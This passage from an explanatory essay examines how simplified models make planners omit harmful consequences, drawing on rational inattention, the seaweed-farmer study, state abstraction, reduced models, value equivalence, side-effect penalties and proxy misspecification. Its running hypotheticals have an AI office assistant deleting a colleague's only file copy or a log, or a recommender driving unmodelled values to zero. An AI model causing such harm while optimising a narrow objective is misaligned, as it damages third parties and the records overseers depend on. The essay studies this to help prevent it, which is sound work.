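With κ = 1, a consideration with Λᵢᵢ = 10 gets a weight of 0.9, one with Λᵢᵢ = 2 gets 0.5, and one with Λᵢᵢ = 0.5 gets exactly 0. So the agent ignores anything that would move its action only slightly, and it underreacts to most of the rest. The exact zeros depend on the form of the attention cost. If the cost grew with the square of mᵢ, every relevant consideration would get some weight. Gabaix contrasts the cutoff with Sims's original model, in which an agent with the same kind of problem reduces its response to every consideration by the same fraction, however small the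 consideration.

To apply this to the meeting, let the assistant's "action" be its estimate of the total harm, and let its loss be half the square of its error. It chooses 5 pm if the estimate is below 1. Its default is that nobody will be late, so each person's loss is a departure of 0.2 from that default. In one version of Gabaix's model, the agent judges each item by its actual size, which makes Λᵢᵢ = 0.2² = 0.04. If κ is 0.05, all ten harms fall below the threshold.

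| How the assistant assesses the harms | Total attention | Estimated harm | Choice | Loss from error plus cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harms, each on its own | 0 | 0 | 5 pm | 2 |
| Ten harms, taking account of how they add up | 8.75 | 1.75 | 2 pm | 0.47 |
| One harm of 2 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2 pm | 0.05 |

In the top row, the assistant chooses wrongly because it assesses the ten harms separately. It calculates that ignoring them all will lose it ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2, while full attention to all ten would lose it 0.5. Ignoring them actually loses it ½ × 2² = 2, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares when all the terms have the same sign. The difference comes from the 90 terms Λᵢⱼ with i ≠ j, which the assistant has set to zero. Restoring them, as in the middle row, is enough to correct the choice.

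Setting those terms to zero amounts to assuming that they are as likely to offset one another as to add up, which is often reasonable. Gabaix illustrates his rule with the sum 20 − 5 + 600 + 12 − 232 + 3 − 10,000 + 454 − 2,000, and suggests that people will keep only 600, −10,000 and −2,000, which gives −11,400. The correct answer is −11,148. The error is about 2% because the six discarded numbers partly cancel. But when ten people all get home late, the harms add up, and the approximation gets worse as the number of people grows.

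Grouping the harms corrects the mistake and takes less attention than considering ten people jointly, but it requires a way to estimate the total without examining each one. Here the assistant can multiply the number of names on the guest list by a rough estimate of how much a late evening bothers someone. It doesn't need to know anything about any particular guest, though the total is only as accurate as that estimate.

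Gabaix acknowledges that his agent's choices depend on how someone frames the problem, and he considers this realistic. His example is a person predicting the growth of real wages, which is wage growth minus inflation. Suppose wages rise by 5% and prices by 4%. She pays full attention to wages but only half attention to inflation, and her default for inflation is zero, so she perceives it as 2%. She then estimates real wage growth at 5 − 2 = 3%, when it is actually 1%. She doesn't make this mistake if she gets a figure for real wage growth directly.

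Even an agent that chose the best possible model would benefit from grouping people together. Value-guided construal, the theory from the maze experiments, scores whole sets of considerations and so avoids the error of assessing each one separately. But if each person in the model carries a penalty of k, considering six of them is worthwhile only when k is below about 0.17 (6k < 1). If "the guests will be late" is a single item, including it is worthwhile whenever k is below 1. When k is between about 0.17 and 1, an agent that represents the ten people separately does best to leave them all out.

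The choice also depends on the default value an agent gives to a variable it neglects, which for Gabaix's agents is typically the expected value. If the assistant assumed by default that late meetings inconvenience the guests by 2 in total, it would choose 2 pm without considering any individual guest. Small harms drop out of the comparison only when the default sets them to zero. The next question is whether experience would correct that default.

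### How an omission can last

In the usual models of rational inattention, the agent knows what is worth attending to, so it can't lose more through inattention than attention would have cost. Joshua Schwartzstein's 2014 model of selective attention drops that assumption. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, adapt it to a farmer who grows the same crop for two seasons on many plots. The yield of a plot depends on N inputs:

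y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N) + ε

Here xⱼ is the level of input j, such as the spacing of the plants, fⱼ is its effect on the yield, and ε is random variation. The farmer believes with probability πⱼ that input j matters at all, and attending to it takes effort e each season. He chooses and remembers the level of each input he attends to. The levels of the other inputs vary at random from plot to plot, and he doesn't remember them.

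A farmer who starts with a low πⱼ may therefore never discover that he is wrong. Suppose that attending to an input costs 1 and would gain him 50 if the input mattered, but he thinks there is a 1% chance that it does. The expected gain is 0.5, so he ignores it. If it does matter, he forgoes a net gain of 49, and he still puts the chance at 1% afterwards because he saw the yields but not the input levels that produced them. Such losses have no upper limit. If the gain were 5,000 and he put the chance at 0.01%, the expected gain would still be 0.5 and he would still ignore the input.

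The farmer has plenty of data. Because he neglects the input, he varies it at random, which makes for a fairly good experiment, but he doesn't record how much of it he used. Hanna and colleagues prove that he would get every input right if he were given a summary showing which level of each one gave the best yield. They also distinguish his neglect from unawareness. Doctors kept dismissing hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might prevent deaths. They knew of the idea but didn't think it important enough to look into.

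The meeting assistant could be in the same position. If it never records who got home late, it will learn nothing from a hundred 5 pm meetings about the harm they do. An assistant that leaves out the guests even though it knows each harm is 0.2 only needs to add the harms up. One that leaves them out because it thinks late meetings bother nobody needs evidence, which it can't collect without paying attention to the guests.

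### Seaweed farmers and pod size

Hanna and colleagues tested the model with seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, attach the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them about 35 to 40 days later. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn.

In 2007 the researchers surveyed 489 farmers, drawn at random from a census of about 2,700. Nearly all of them could state the distance between their lines and had a view on the best distance between pods. But 86% couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess what the best size might be. The researchers weighed the pods and found that sizes varied a good deal, even within one farmer's plot.

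The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers, chosen at random. In one version, 65 farmers cut pods as usual and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. The other version, with 52 farmers, used a wider range of sizes and also compared gaps of 15 and 20 centimetres between pods. The farmers helped plant the pods or watched, and saw the weighing and the recorded results.

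The best gap was 15 centimetres for 80% of the farmers in the trial that compared gaps, and most farmers already used it. Changing pod size, however, was predicted to raise incomes. Among the sizes a farmer already planted, the median predicted gain in income was 7% for moving from the average size to the best and 23% for moving from the worst to the best. In the trial with a wider range of sizes, the median predicted gain from moving to the best one was 38%. These projections from trial yields assume constant prices and no other changes in method, and nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. Still, the model predicts this contrast between pod size and spacing.

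Taking part in a trial made no significant difference to what farmers did in the next cycle. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, talked him through it and pointed out the size that had done best. About two months later, the share of farmers reporting a change of technique was 16 percentage points higher than in the control group, where 11% reported one. Their pods were also about 7 grams heavier than the control group's. The average pod had weighed 106 grams at the start.

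The evidence that the summary changed behaviour is only suggestive. The 7-gram difference is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level after controlling for fixed differences between farmers. The change in measured pod size between the two follow-up surveys is clearer (p = 0.003, or 0.015 with those controls). For self-reported changes, the difference between the effects before and after the summary isn't significant. The farmers also knew that a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to study the raw results. Hanna and colleagues reply that the farmers had to wait for the summary and could have benefited from the lesson in the meantime.

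Other explanations don't fit the whole pattern as well. If the farmers couldn't do the arithmetic, they should have got the spacing wrong too. The differences in size were large enough to detect, since a farmer's pods typically spanned a range of about 39 grams, more than a third of the average pod's weight. And if the farmers had good reasons for their pod sizes, such as avoiding the labour of careful cutting, the summary shouldn't have led them to change those sizes.

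Hanna and colleagues see possible signs of the same problem in surgery. Deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a 19-item surgical checklist. Checklists help people who forget a step, but the researchers suggest that they may also make surgeons attend to steps they undervalue, such as having everyone in the room introduce themselves. Nobody had asked the surgeons beforehand which steps they thought mattered, so the hospital figures can't separate these explanations.

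One reason the farmers noticed spacing and not size may be that the gaps between pods are still visible at harvest, when the farmer sees his yield, but a pod's original size isn't. He would have to remember the size for five weeks to connect it to the yield. Experience with other crops may also have misled the farmers, if seed spacing usually affects yield and seed size doesn't. Hanna and colleagues mention farmers in northern India who put blankets over the hoods of their tractors in cold weather, which can make the engine overheat. These farmers had used bullocks before, which do need protection from the cold.

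The number of inputs matters too. Suppose each input has a probability p of being important, and the farmer has a probability q of giving any one of them a high πⱼ, whether or not it is important. The probability that he initially dismisses at least one important input is then

1 − (pq + 1 − p)^N

A farmer who rarely dismisses an input that matters will still almost certainly dismiss one once there are enough inputs. If the chance of this mistake is 1% for each input, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making at least one is about 10% for 10 inputs, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

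## Simplified models in automated planning

Automated planning also becomes harder as the number of variables grows. A planner that describes each situation with 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ possible states, just over a billion, and every extra fact doubles the number. Designers shrink such problems by merging states, by leaving out some of the possible outcomes of each action, or by having the program learn a model that predicts only the reward its plans will earn. These simplifications have exact definitions, so researchers can work out which consequences each one may leave out.

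### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function that assigns each state of the full problem to a group, and the planner treats each group as a single state. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier describe an early technique for building the groups automatically, so that a planner can quickly find a nearly optimal plan without listing every state.

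Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted existing methods of state abstraction into five types, according to what the states in a group must have in common. The strictest type is also known as bisimulation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it as a grouping in which two states can share a group only if every action has the same reward in both and the same chance of leading to each group.

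The table applies the five types to two states of the shared-drive example, which differ only in whether the colleague has another copy of her file. With the log counted, deleting the folder is worth −43 if she has no other copy and 7 if she has one. Archiving is worth 9 in both states. The middle column comes from Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, which summarises the earlier proofs.

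| What grouped states must share | Is the best plan for the groups also best in the full problem? | Can the two shared-drive states share a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Always | No |
| The value of every action under every plan | Always | No |
| The value of every action under the best plan | Always | No |
| The best action and its value | Always | Yes |
| The best action | Not always | Yes |

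A planner that groups states by their best action and that action's value can merge these two states, because archiving is best in both and worth the same. It will still archive the folder, but its model now contains only an average value for deleting, somewhere between −43 and 7, and no longer shows when deleting would be disastrous. If there were no log in the folder, deleting would be worth 10 whenever the colleague had another copy. The best actions would then differ, and the planner would have to keep the states separate. This kind of grouping preserves a harm only where it affects the best action or its value. If the reward counted only free disk space, all five methods could merge the two states.

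Grouping states by their best action alone can mislead a planner because earlier choices depend on how good each state is. Suppose the assistant can open one of two folders, and archiving is the best thing to do with either. Archiving the first is worth 9 and the second 4, but opening the first takes 1 more unit of effort. If the planner merges the two, it gives them the same value, so opening the second looks better by 1 even though opening the first is better by 4.

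Walsh and colleagues' example is a small grid world in which each state has a position, a colour and a counter. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, there are 10,000 states for each position. One action's reward depends on the colour, so a planner that preserves the value of every action must keep the colour, although it can drop the counter. The agent never has a good reason to take that action, so a planner that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour too.

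A planner generally has to solve the full problem before it can find groupings like these, which defeats the purpose (the ideal construal in the maze experiments had the same drawback). Walsh and colleagues suggest solving several sample problems instead, noting every feature that matters in at least one of them, and using only those features in new problems of the same kind. With enough samples, the first four types of grouping still lead to optimal plans. But the method may drop something important if there are few samples or the new problem is unusual. For example, if none of the sample offices kept the only copy of a file on a shared drive, the planner would learn to ignore whether colleagues have other copies.

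Exact merging also saves little when no two states are alike. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore merge states that are nearly alike and prove limits on how much worse the resulting behaviour can be. If the value of each action varies by at most ε within a group, the planner loses at most 2ε on a single decision, the same limit as for small omissions. It could lose 2,000ε over 1,000 separate decisions, so differences that are negligible in one decision may matter over many.

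### Keeping only some outcomes

A planner can also keep all the states but assume that each action has fewer possible results. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies this for agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Let θ(s, a) be the set of states that action a can lead to from state s. A reduced model replaces it with a smaller set, θ′(s, a), and rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1. The simplest version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, which removes all uncertainty from the model. If an omitted outcome occurs while the agent is carrying out its plan, the agent stops and makes a new plan from its current state.

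This crude method can work very well. The planner FF-Replan used it to win the 2004 international probabilistic planning competition. However, it relies on the agent noticing when something has gone wrong and being able to recover. The colleague has another copy of her file with probability 0.9, so a model with only the most likely outcome predicts that deleting the folder won't hurt her. If she has no other copy, no new plan will bring the file back. And if the assistant's states don't record other people's files, the assistant won't notice that anything went wrong.

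Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a robot travelling on a sidewalk beside a street. The robot has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. At both speeds it will most likely stay on the sidewalk, so a model that keeps only the most likely outcome shows no difference in risk, and the robot goes fast. Suppose that high speed saves 1 unit of time and that ending up in the street is as bad as losing 50 units (both numbers are invented). The expected loss from sliding is then 5 units at high speed and 1 at low speed, so going fast is worse by 3 units after counting the 1 unit it saves.

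With the reduced model, the robot also has no plan for what to do if it ends up in the street, so it has to stop there and make one. A self-driving car has a similar problem if it misses its turn and has to replan in the middle of an intersection.

### Replanning in dangerous places

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein treat this need to replan in a dangerous place as a negative side effect of the reduced model M′. They define the set of states where it can happen as

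NSE(M′) = {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ is not in θ′(s, a)}

T(s, a, s′) is the real probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and D(s′) is true if a person has marked s′ as unsafe for replanning. The set includes being in the street because the robot can slide there, a person has marked it as unsafe, and the model leaves it out.

A planner that used the full model everywhere would have no such states, but it would lose the time that a reduced model saves. The researchers add detail in the states that lead to risky ones, because the robot needs to predict the slide before it happens and detail in the risky states alone would come too late. Their "0/1 reduced model" gives an action either its most likely outcome or all of its outcomes. To choose between these, the program generates small sample problems by taking random walks through the full problem, solves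 them, and estimates how likely the agent is to reach a risky state. In the experiments, it used thirty samples and switched to full detail wherever the estimated probability was 0.25 or more.

This threshold would need care with the sidewalk robot. A single move has a 0.1 chance of ending in the street at high speed and a 0.02 chance at low speed, so a program that planned only one move ahead would leave out the slide at both speeds. The chance of at least one slide passes 0.25 after three moves at high speed and after fifteen at low speed. A person marks each state only as risky or not, so the rule also doesn't account for how bad each risky state is.

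The researchers tested the method in three other domains but didn't simulate the robot. In the first, an electric car parked at a charging station decides when to buy and sell electricity, and its owner may leave early. A state is risky if the car can no longer reach the charge its owner wants before the owner leaves. The researchers based these problems on four months of charging records from an American university campus. In the second domain, a racing car has a 0.1 chance of slipping and a 0.2 chance of a random change in acceleration, and the risks include walls and potholes. In the third, a boat sails across a grid while the wind changes direction.

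They compared the 0/1 model with a model that kept only the most likely outcome of each action and one that kept two outcomes for every action. Each result is an average over 100 simulated trials, and the table averages these results over the versions of each domain. Extra cost is relative to the best possible plan, and time saved is relative to solving the full problem.

| Domain | Outcomes in the model | Times in a risky state without a plan | Extra cost | Time saved |
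|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging | Most likely one | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
| Car charging | Two | 8.5 | 35% | 25% |
| Car charging | One or all (0/1) | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racetrack | Most likely one | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| Racetrack | Two | 7.0 | 17% | 80% |
| Racetrack | One or all (0/1) | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
| Sailing | Most likely one | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
| Sailing | Two | 20.4 | 34% | 67% |
| Sailing | One or all (0/1) | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

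On average, the 0/1 model led to the fewest side effects and the lowest cost in every domain, while keeping most of the time savings. However, the two-outcome model led to fewer side effects on two of the six racetracks. The choice of which outcomes to add matters, because adding them without regard to risk sometimes made results worse. On two of the six sailing problems, the two-outcome model led to more encounters with risky states than the one-outcome model, with averages of 33 and 10 on one of them.

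The charging problems are especially relevant to the difference between omission and indifference because their reward function includes a large penalty for failing to reach the charge the owner wants. The planner with one outcome per action therefore took this harm into account, but still incurred the penalty because its model left out the events that led to the failure. This is direct evidence that a simplified model can cause harm even when the objective is complete.

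But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein count a side effect only when the agent reaches a risky state without a plan ready for it. If the robot had a plan ready for the street, it could slide there just as often and hit a cyclist, and they would count no side effects. None of their domains contains a third party, since the risks are to the car's owner or to the agent's own progress. Their method also depends on a person describing the risky states beforehand, so it can't protect against harms nobody has thought of. They leave identifying risks automatically to future work.

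### Models that predict only value

Many programs learn their models from experience. The designers usually train such a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited size should concentrate on what the agent needs for planning. They start from the Bellman operator, which calculates the value of following a plan π for one step when v gives the value of each state it might lead to:

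T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the reward and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of plans and a set of functions v if T_π v is the same in both models for every plan and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can preserve the size of a harm without representing the harm. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that deleting the folder has a 0.1 chance of leading to a state worth −50 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. A model in which deleting always leads to a state worth −5 is value equivalent for this function. An assistant that plans with it will treat deletion as a loss of 5, but nothing in the model corresponds to a colleague losing her file. If the designers later decide that losing the file is ten times as bad, they can't work out from the model which predictions to change. Each function they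 add to the set that the model must match rules out more of the simplified models, and if they require equivalence for every plan and every function, only the true model is left.

Grimm and colleagues compared training a model for value equivalence with training it to predict the next state, using two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task. Value equivalence generally produced better plans when the models were the same size, and its advantage was largest when they had to be very small.

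*Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), requires only that the model give the right total value for each plan. The researchers prove that the best plan in such a model is also the best plan in the real environment, as long as the model gives the right value for every deterministic plan (one that always takes the same action in the same state). Suppose a state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every plan depends only on x. The model can then make any predictions about y without making the agent's plans worse. The researchers intend y to stand for details such as the background of an image.

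For an assistant whose reward is free disk space, the colleague's file belongs to y. The model may predict that the file survives deletion, or that it vanishes when someone opens a calendar, and training counts neither mistake as an error. A harm that the designers leave out of the reward can therefore be missing from the model too. If the reward instead subtracts 50 for destroying the colleague's only copy, the value of deleting depends on the file, and a model that leaves out the loss is no longer value equivalent.

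This protection covers only the plans for which the designers made the model accurate. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out even one deterministic plan can void the guarantee, because that plan may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it. A model can also overvalue a harmful plan. Suppose the assistant's model correctly values archiving at 9, but the designers trained it only on plans that never delete the folder. The model may then value deleting at 10, in which case the assistant will delete the folder even though its reward counts the colleague's loss.

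These ideas roughly describe how some successful programs simplify. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and Atari video games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero also reduces an upper limit on its value-equivalence error. When they modified MuZero to exploit this connection, its performance on Atari games improved slightly. In a game, ignoring whatever doesn't affect the score is usually safe, because the score covers everything the designers care about. An AI office assistant that ignored everything that didn't affect its reward would be much more likely to harm someone.

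Even a value-equivalent model may be too complex for an agent to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, therefore allow some error. They take up Simon's suggestion that an agent can satisfice by finding the best solution to a simplified world. Their algorithm looks for the model that keeps the least information about the environment while holding the expected squared error in its Bellman values to at most D. The designers can also fix the amount of information the agent can hold, and the algorithm then finds the model with the smallest error. If the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each, its expected total loss compared with acting optimally is at most

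√(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2KH√D

R(D) is the smallest amount of information that keeps the error within D, and Γ limits how much the agent loses for each unit of information it gains. The square root on the left bounds the losses while the agent is learning, and 2KH√D bounds the losses from using a simplified model. With 10 steps per episode and D = 0.0001, simplification loses at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 per episode, out of a maximum possible reward of 10. The researchers assume a suitable Γ exists and leave open how to run the algorithm on large problems.

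In an example from Arumugam and Van Roy, an environment has many separate parts, and the nth part can contribute a reward of at most 1/n. An agent with little capacity learns about the first few parts and ignores the rest, so it leaves out the smallest rewards first, whoever they affect. Arumugam and Van Roy call the ignored parts' contribution negligible, but that depends on how many there are. Parts 11 to 100 could together contribute up to 2.26, more than twice the first part's maximum. Their error measure applies to the total reward, so an agent that used it correctly would avoid the mistake of the assistant that assessed each meeting guest's loss separately.

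### Penalties on change

So far, someone has had to specify the harms, either in the reward or by marking states as risky. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising change in general. The agent maximises its task reward minus β times a penalty, where β is a weight the designers choose.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2019. It measures how far the agent's actions have put possible states out of reach:

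penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(x | baseline) − R(x | now))

R(x | s) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It ranges from 0 if the agent can't reach x to 1 if it easily can. The baseline is typically the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose the assistant's states record whether the folder is in place, archived or deleted. If it does nothing, it can still reach all three. The same is true after archiving, because it can restore the folder, so archiving has a penalty of 0. After deleting the folder it can't reach the other two states, so deleting has a penalty of 2/3. Deleting is worth 10 − (2/3)β and archiving is worth 9. The assistant will therefore archive whenever β is above 1.5, even if it has no information about the colleague or the log.

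Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states:

penalty = average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. If one of the goals is to open a file in the folder, deleting the folder reduces this value from 1 to 0, while archiving leaves it at 1. The auxiliary goals don't have to be things anyone wants. A drastic action often changes how well the agent can achieve many different goals, so even arbitrary goals may reveal it. The penalty counts increases as well as decreases, which also discourages the agent from gaining abilities it doesn't need.

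Neither penalty can account for changes that the agent's states or auxiliary goals don't cover. If the assistant's states record only free disk space, relative reachability gives deleting the folder a penalty of 0, because the assistant can fill the disk again and return to any earlier level. Attainable utility preservation does the same if all the auxiliary goals concern disk space. Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly classify relative reachability as a method for side effects that the agent can observe. Penalties based on the agent's own abilities can also miss harm to others, as when the agent kept a shared tool it no longer needed.

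The penalty may also count changes that don't matter to anyone. In the example, deleting a folder of junk has the same penalty as deleting a thesis, so the assistant will archive both if β is high and delete both if β is low.

Feedback from people can help with both problems. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent uses feedback to learn a penalty for each side effect based on its severity, so it doesn't have to observe the harm itself. It then minimizes the penalty while keeping the loss in task performance within a set allowance. Archiving the folder loses 1 unit of task value, so the assistant can do that if the allowance is 1, but it has to delete the folder if the allowance is 0.5. The researchers think this method is unsuitable for safety-critical harms because it puts the task first. They also warn that feedback can be expensive to collect, biased or late.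 Late feedback is a particular problem for irreversible harms.

Designers who combine a penalty with a simplified model also have to include the penalty in the reward before they train the model. Suppose they train an assistant's value-equivalent model with free disk space as the only reward, then add a penalty for making states unreachable. The model may have dropped the information about which files still exist, in which case the assistant can't use it to predict the penalty for deleting them. If the reward includes the penalty from the start, a value-equivalent model has to predict it for every plan in the training set.

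## Why the missing consequences might tend to be harms

The methods described so far leave out whatever seems least relevant to the agent's choice, and none of them treats effects on other people differently from effects on the agent. There is still an argument that bounded planners will tend to leave out harms that they would count if they considered them. It has five premises:

1. An agent's model covers less than its preferences do.
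2. The agent decides what to put in the model using estimates of relevance that it makes beforehand.
3. These estimates are too low for effects that are rare, delayed, spread over many people or never reported back.
4. Side effects, third-party harms and oversight consequences are often effects of these kinds.
5. What the agent leaves out is bad more often than good.

The first four premises imply only that planners tend to overlook effects on others, which could be good or bad. The fifth premise is the hardest to establish.

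### Preferences that reach further than the model

A preference can cover cases its owner has never thought about. A rule against destroying anyone's only copy of their work is one short sentence, and it applies to every file on every drive. To act on it, an assistant needs a model that records which files exist, who owns them and where the other copies are, and that model takes up far more memory than the rule.

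Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why a machine may not know about its side effects. Designers find side effects hard to identify in advance, the machine may be used in a different setting from the one it was tested in, and people and cultures differ in which side effects they mind. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and got caught in it. This problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

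The first premise is false for an agent with very narrow preferences, such as one that values only free disk space. Any harm it does to others comes from indifference, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

The second premise holds for most agents that simplify to save computation. A just-in-time planner is a partial exception because it doesn't estimate relevance, but it too selects consequences by something other than how much they matter.

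### Estimates that are too low

Suppose that deleting a folder destroys someone's only copy of its contents once in 100 times, and an assistant estimates this risk from its own record of 50 deletions. There is a 61% chance that none of those deletions destroyed an only copy, in which case the assistant will estimate the risk at zero. Otherwise, it will estimate 2% or more, which is too high. The average estimate across many such assistants is correct, so rarity alone doesn't bias the estimates. But most of the assistants underestimate the risk, and that mistake is harder to correct than an overestimate.

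An effect that is rare overall can also be common for a few people. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. This happens often in a home full of rugs, even if it looks negligible when averaged over all homes.

Missing reports do bias the average. In the shared-drive example, deleting the folder had a 0.1 chance of destroying the colleague's only copy, which made the expected loss 5. If people report only one such loss in ten, the assistant will learn a probability of 0.01 and an expected loss of 0.5. Leaving the log aside, it will then delete the folder, because the task value of deleting is 1 higher than that of archiving. It would choose correctly if people reported more than one loss in five. A delay has the same effect if the assistant stops keeping track before the loss appears. The assistant can also leave out harms spread over many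 people, even when it knows the size of each one, as with the ten guests who got home late.

This premise is plausible, but it depends on how the agent makes its estimates. An assistant that knew people reported one loss in ten could multiply the reported losses by ten. It could also start from a cautious assumption about risks it has never seen.

### Which effects are easy to overlook

An agent can complete its task without learning anything about its side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that designers can fairly easily identify a side effect that stops the agent from finishing, but that other side effects are typically hard to identify at design time. Side effects that harm a third party take longer to be reported. The colleague may not look for her file for months, and she may not know that the assistant deleted it. A missing log usually matters only if someone later needs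 to investigate something, so the resulting harm is often rare and delayed.

The effects that are easy to overlook overlap with the effects on other people, but there are many exceptions. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house, which the household could hardly have missed. The Indonesian seaweed farmers overlooked the size of their pods, which affected their own harvest.

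### Omission alone creates no bias

Suppose an agent overlooks many effects on others. Whether these effects tend to be harms depends on how they relate to the consequences in its model.

Let M be the modelled value of a plan and O the value of everything the model omits. Suppose that across the available plans both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is r. Then

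O = r · M + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is random variation unrelated to M. The agent looks at n plans and chooses the one with the highest M. Since it chooses without regard to Z, the average of Z for the chosen plan is zero, and so

E[O of the chosen plan] = r · E[highest M among n plans]

The expected highest M is about 1.54 for 10 plans and 2.51 for 100.

If r is 0, the expected value of the omitted consequences is 0, however many plans the agent compares. The omitted consequences are no more likely to be harms than benefits. The agent still does worse than one with a complete model, averaging a total of 1.54 from 10 plans instead of 2.18.

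If r is −0.5 and the agent chooses among 10 plans, the omitted consequences of the chosen plan average −0.77 and are bad on balance about 80% of the time. With 100 plans, they average −1.25 and are bad on balance about 92% of the time. They get worse because searching more plans turns up higher modelled values, and plans with higher modelled values tend to have worse omitted consequences.

The total value M + O may still rise. If the omitted consequences have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the expected total is

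(1 + rσ) · E[highest M among n plans]

This falls with more search when rσ is below −1, that is, when each extra unit of modelled value comes with more than one unit of omitted harm on average.

| Correlation r | Spread of omitted value σ | Omitted value, 10 plans | Omitted value, 100 plans | Total, 10 plans | Total, 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2.31 | 3.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
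| −0.5 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.25 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 3 | −2.31 | −3.76 | −0.77 | −1.25 |

In the bottom row, the agent would do better to pick a plan at random, which would give an average total of 0.

The correlation also affects whether simplifying is worthwhile. Suppose the agent has time to compare either 10 plans with a complete model or 100 with the simplified one, and σ is 1. If r is 0, the simplified model gives the higher expected total, 2.51 against 2.18. If r is −0.5, the complete model does, with 1.54 against 1.25.

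This problem differs from the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. An agent whose estimates contain random errors tends to choose a plan it has overestimated, even if its model leaves nothing out. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this curse to overfitting in machine learning. In the calculation above, however, the agent knows the modelled value of every plan exactly.

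Assuming normal distributions may also make the problem look milder than it is. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study selection for a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent discrepancy. If both are normal, harder selection gradually becomes less useful but doesn't become harmful. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and further selection then makes things worse. They suggest that in such cases it may be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 14% of options, even if the measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99. Deleting a company's entire archive would be an extreme example, since it frees far more space than any other plan because it destroys so much.

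The fifth premise could be true if the omitted consequences of acting tend to be worse when the modelled gain is larger, or if they are bad on average whatever the modelled gain. There are arguments for both possibilities.

### Competition for the same resources

The goods an agent models often draw on the same limited resource as the goods it leaves out. On a full drive, a colleague's files take up space that could otherwise be free, so an assistant that ranks plans by free space is also ranking them by how much of other people's material they remove.

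In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a set of attributes and assume that a person values more of each. Limited resources restrict how high the attributes can go together, and each has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and score higher.

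This needn't leave the person worse off. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level when two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that utility is compact). The second is that the lower bound of some attribute the proxy omits is low enough.

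Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table follows one possible path, with an invented starting point and lower bounds of zero.

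| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

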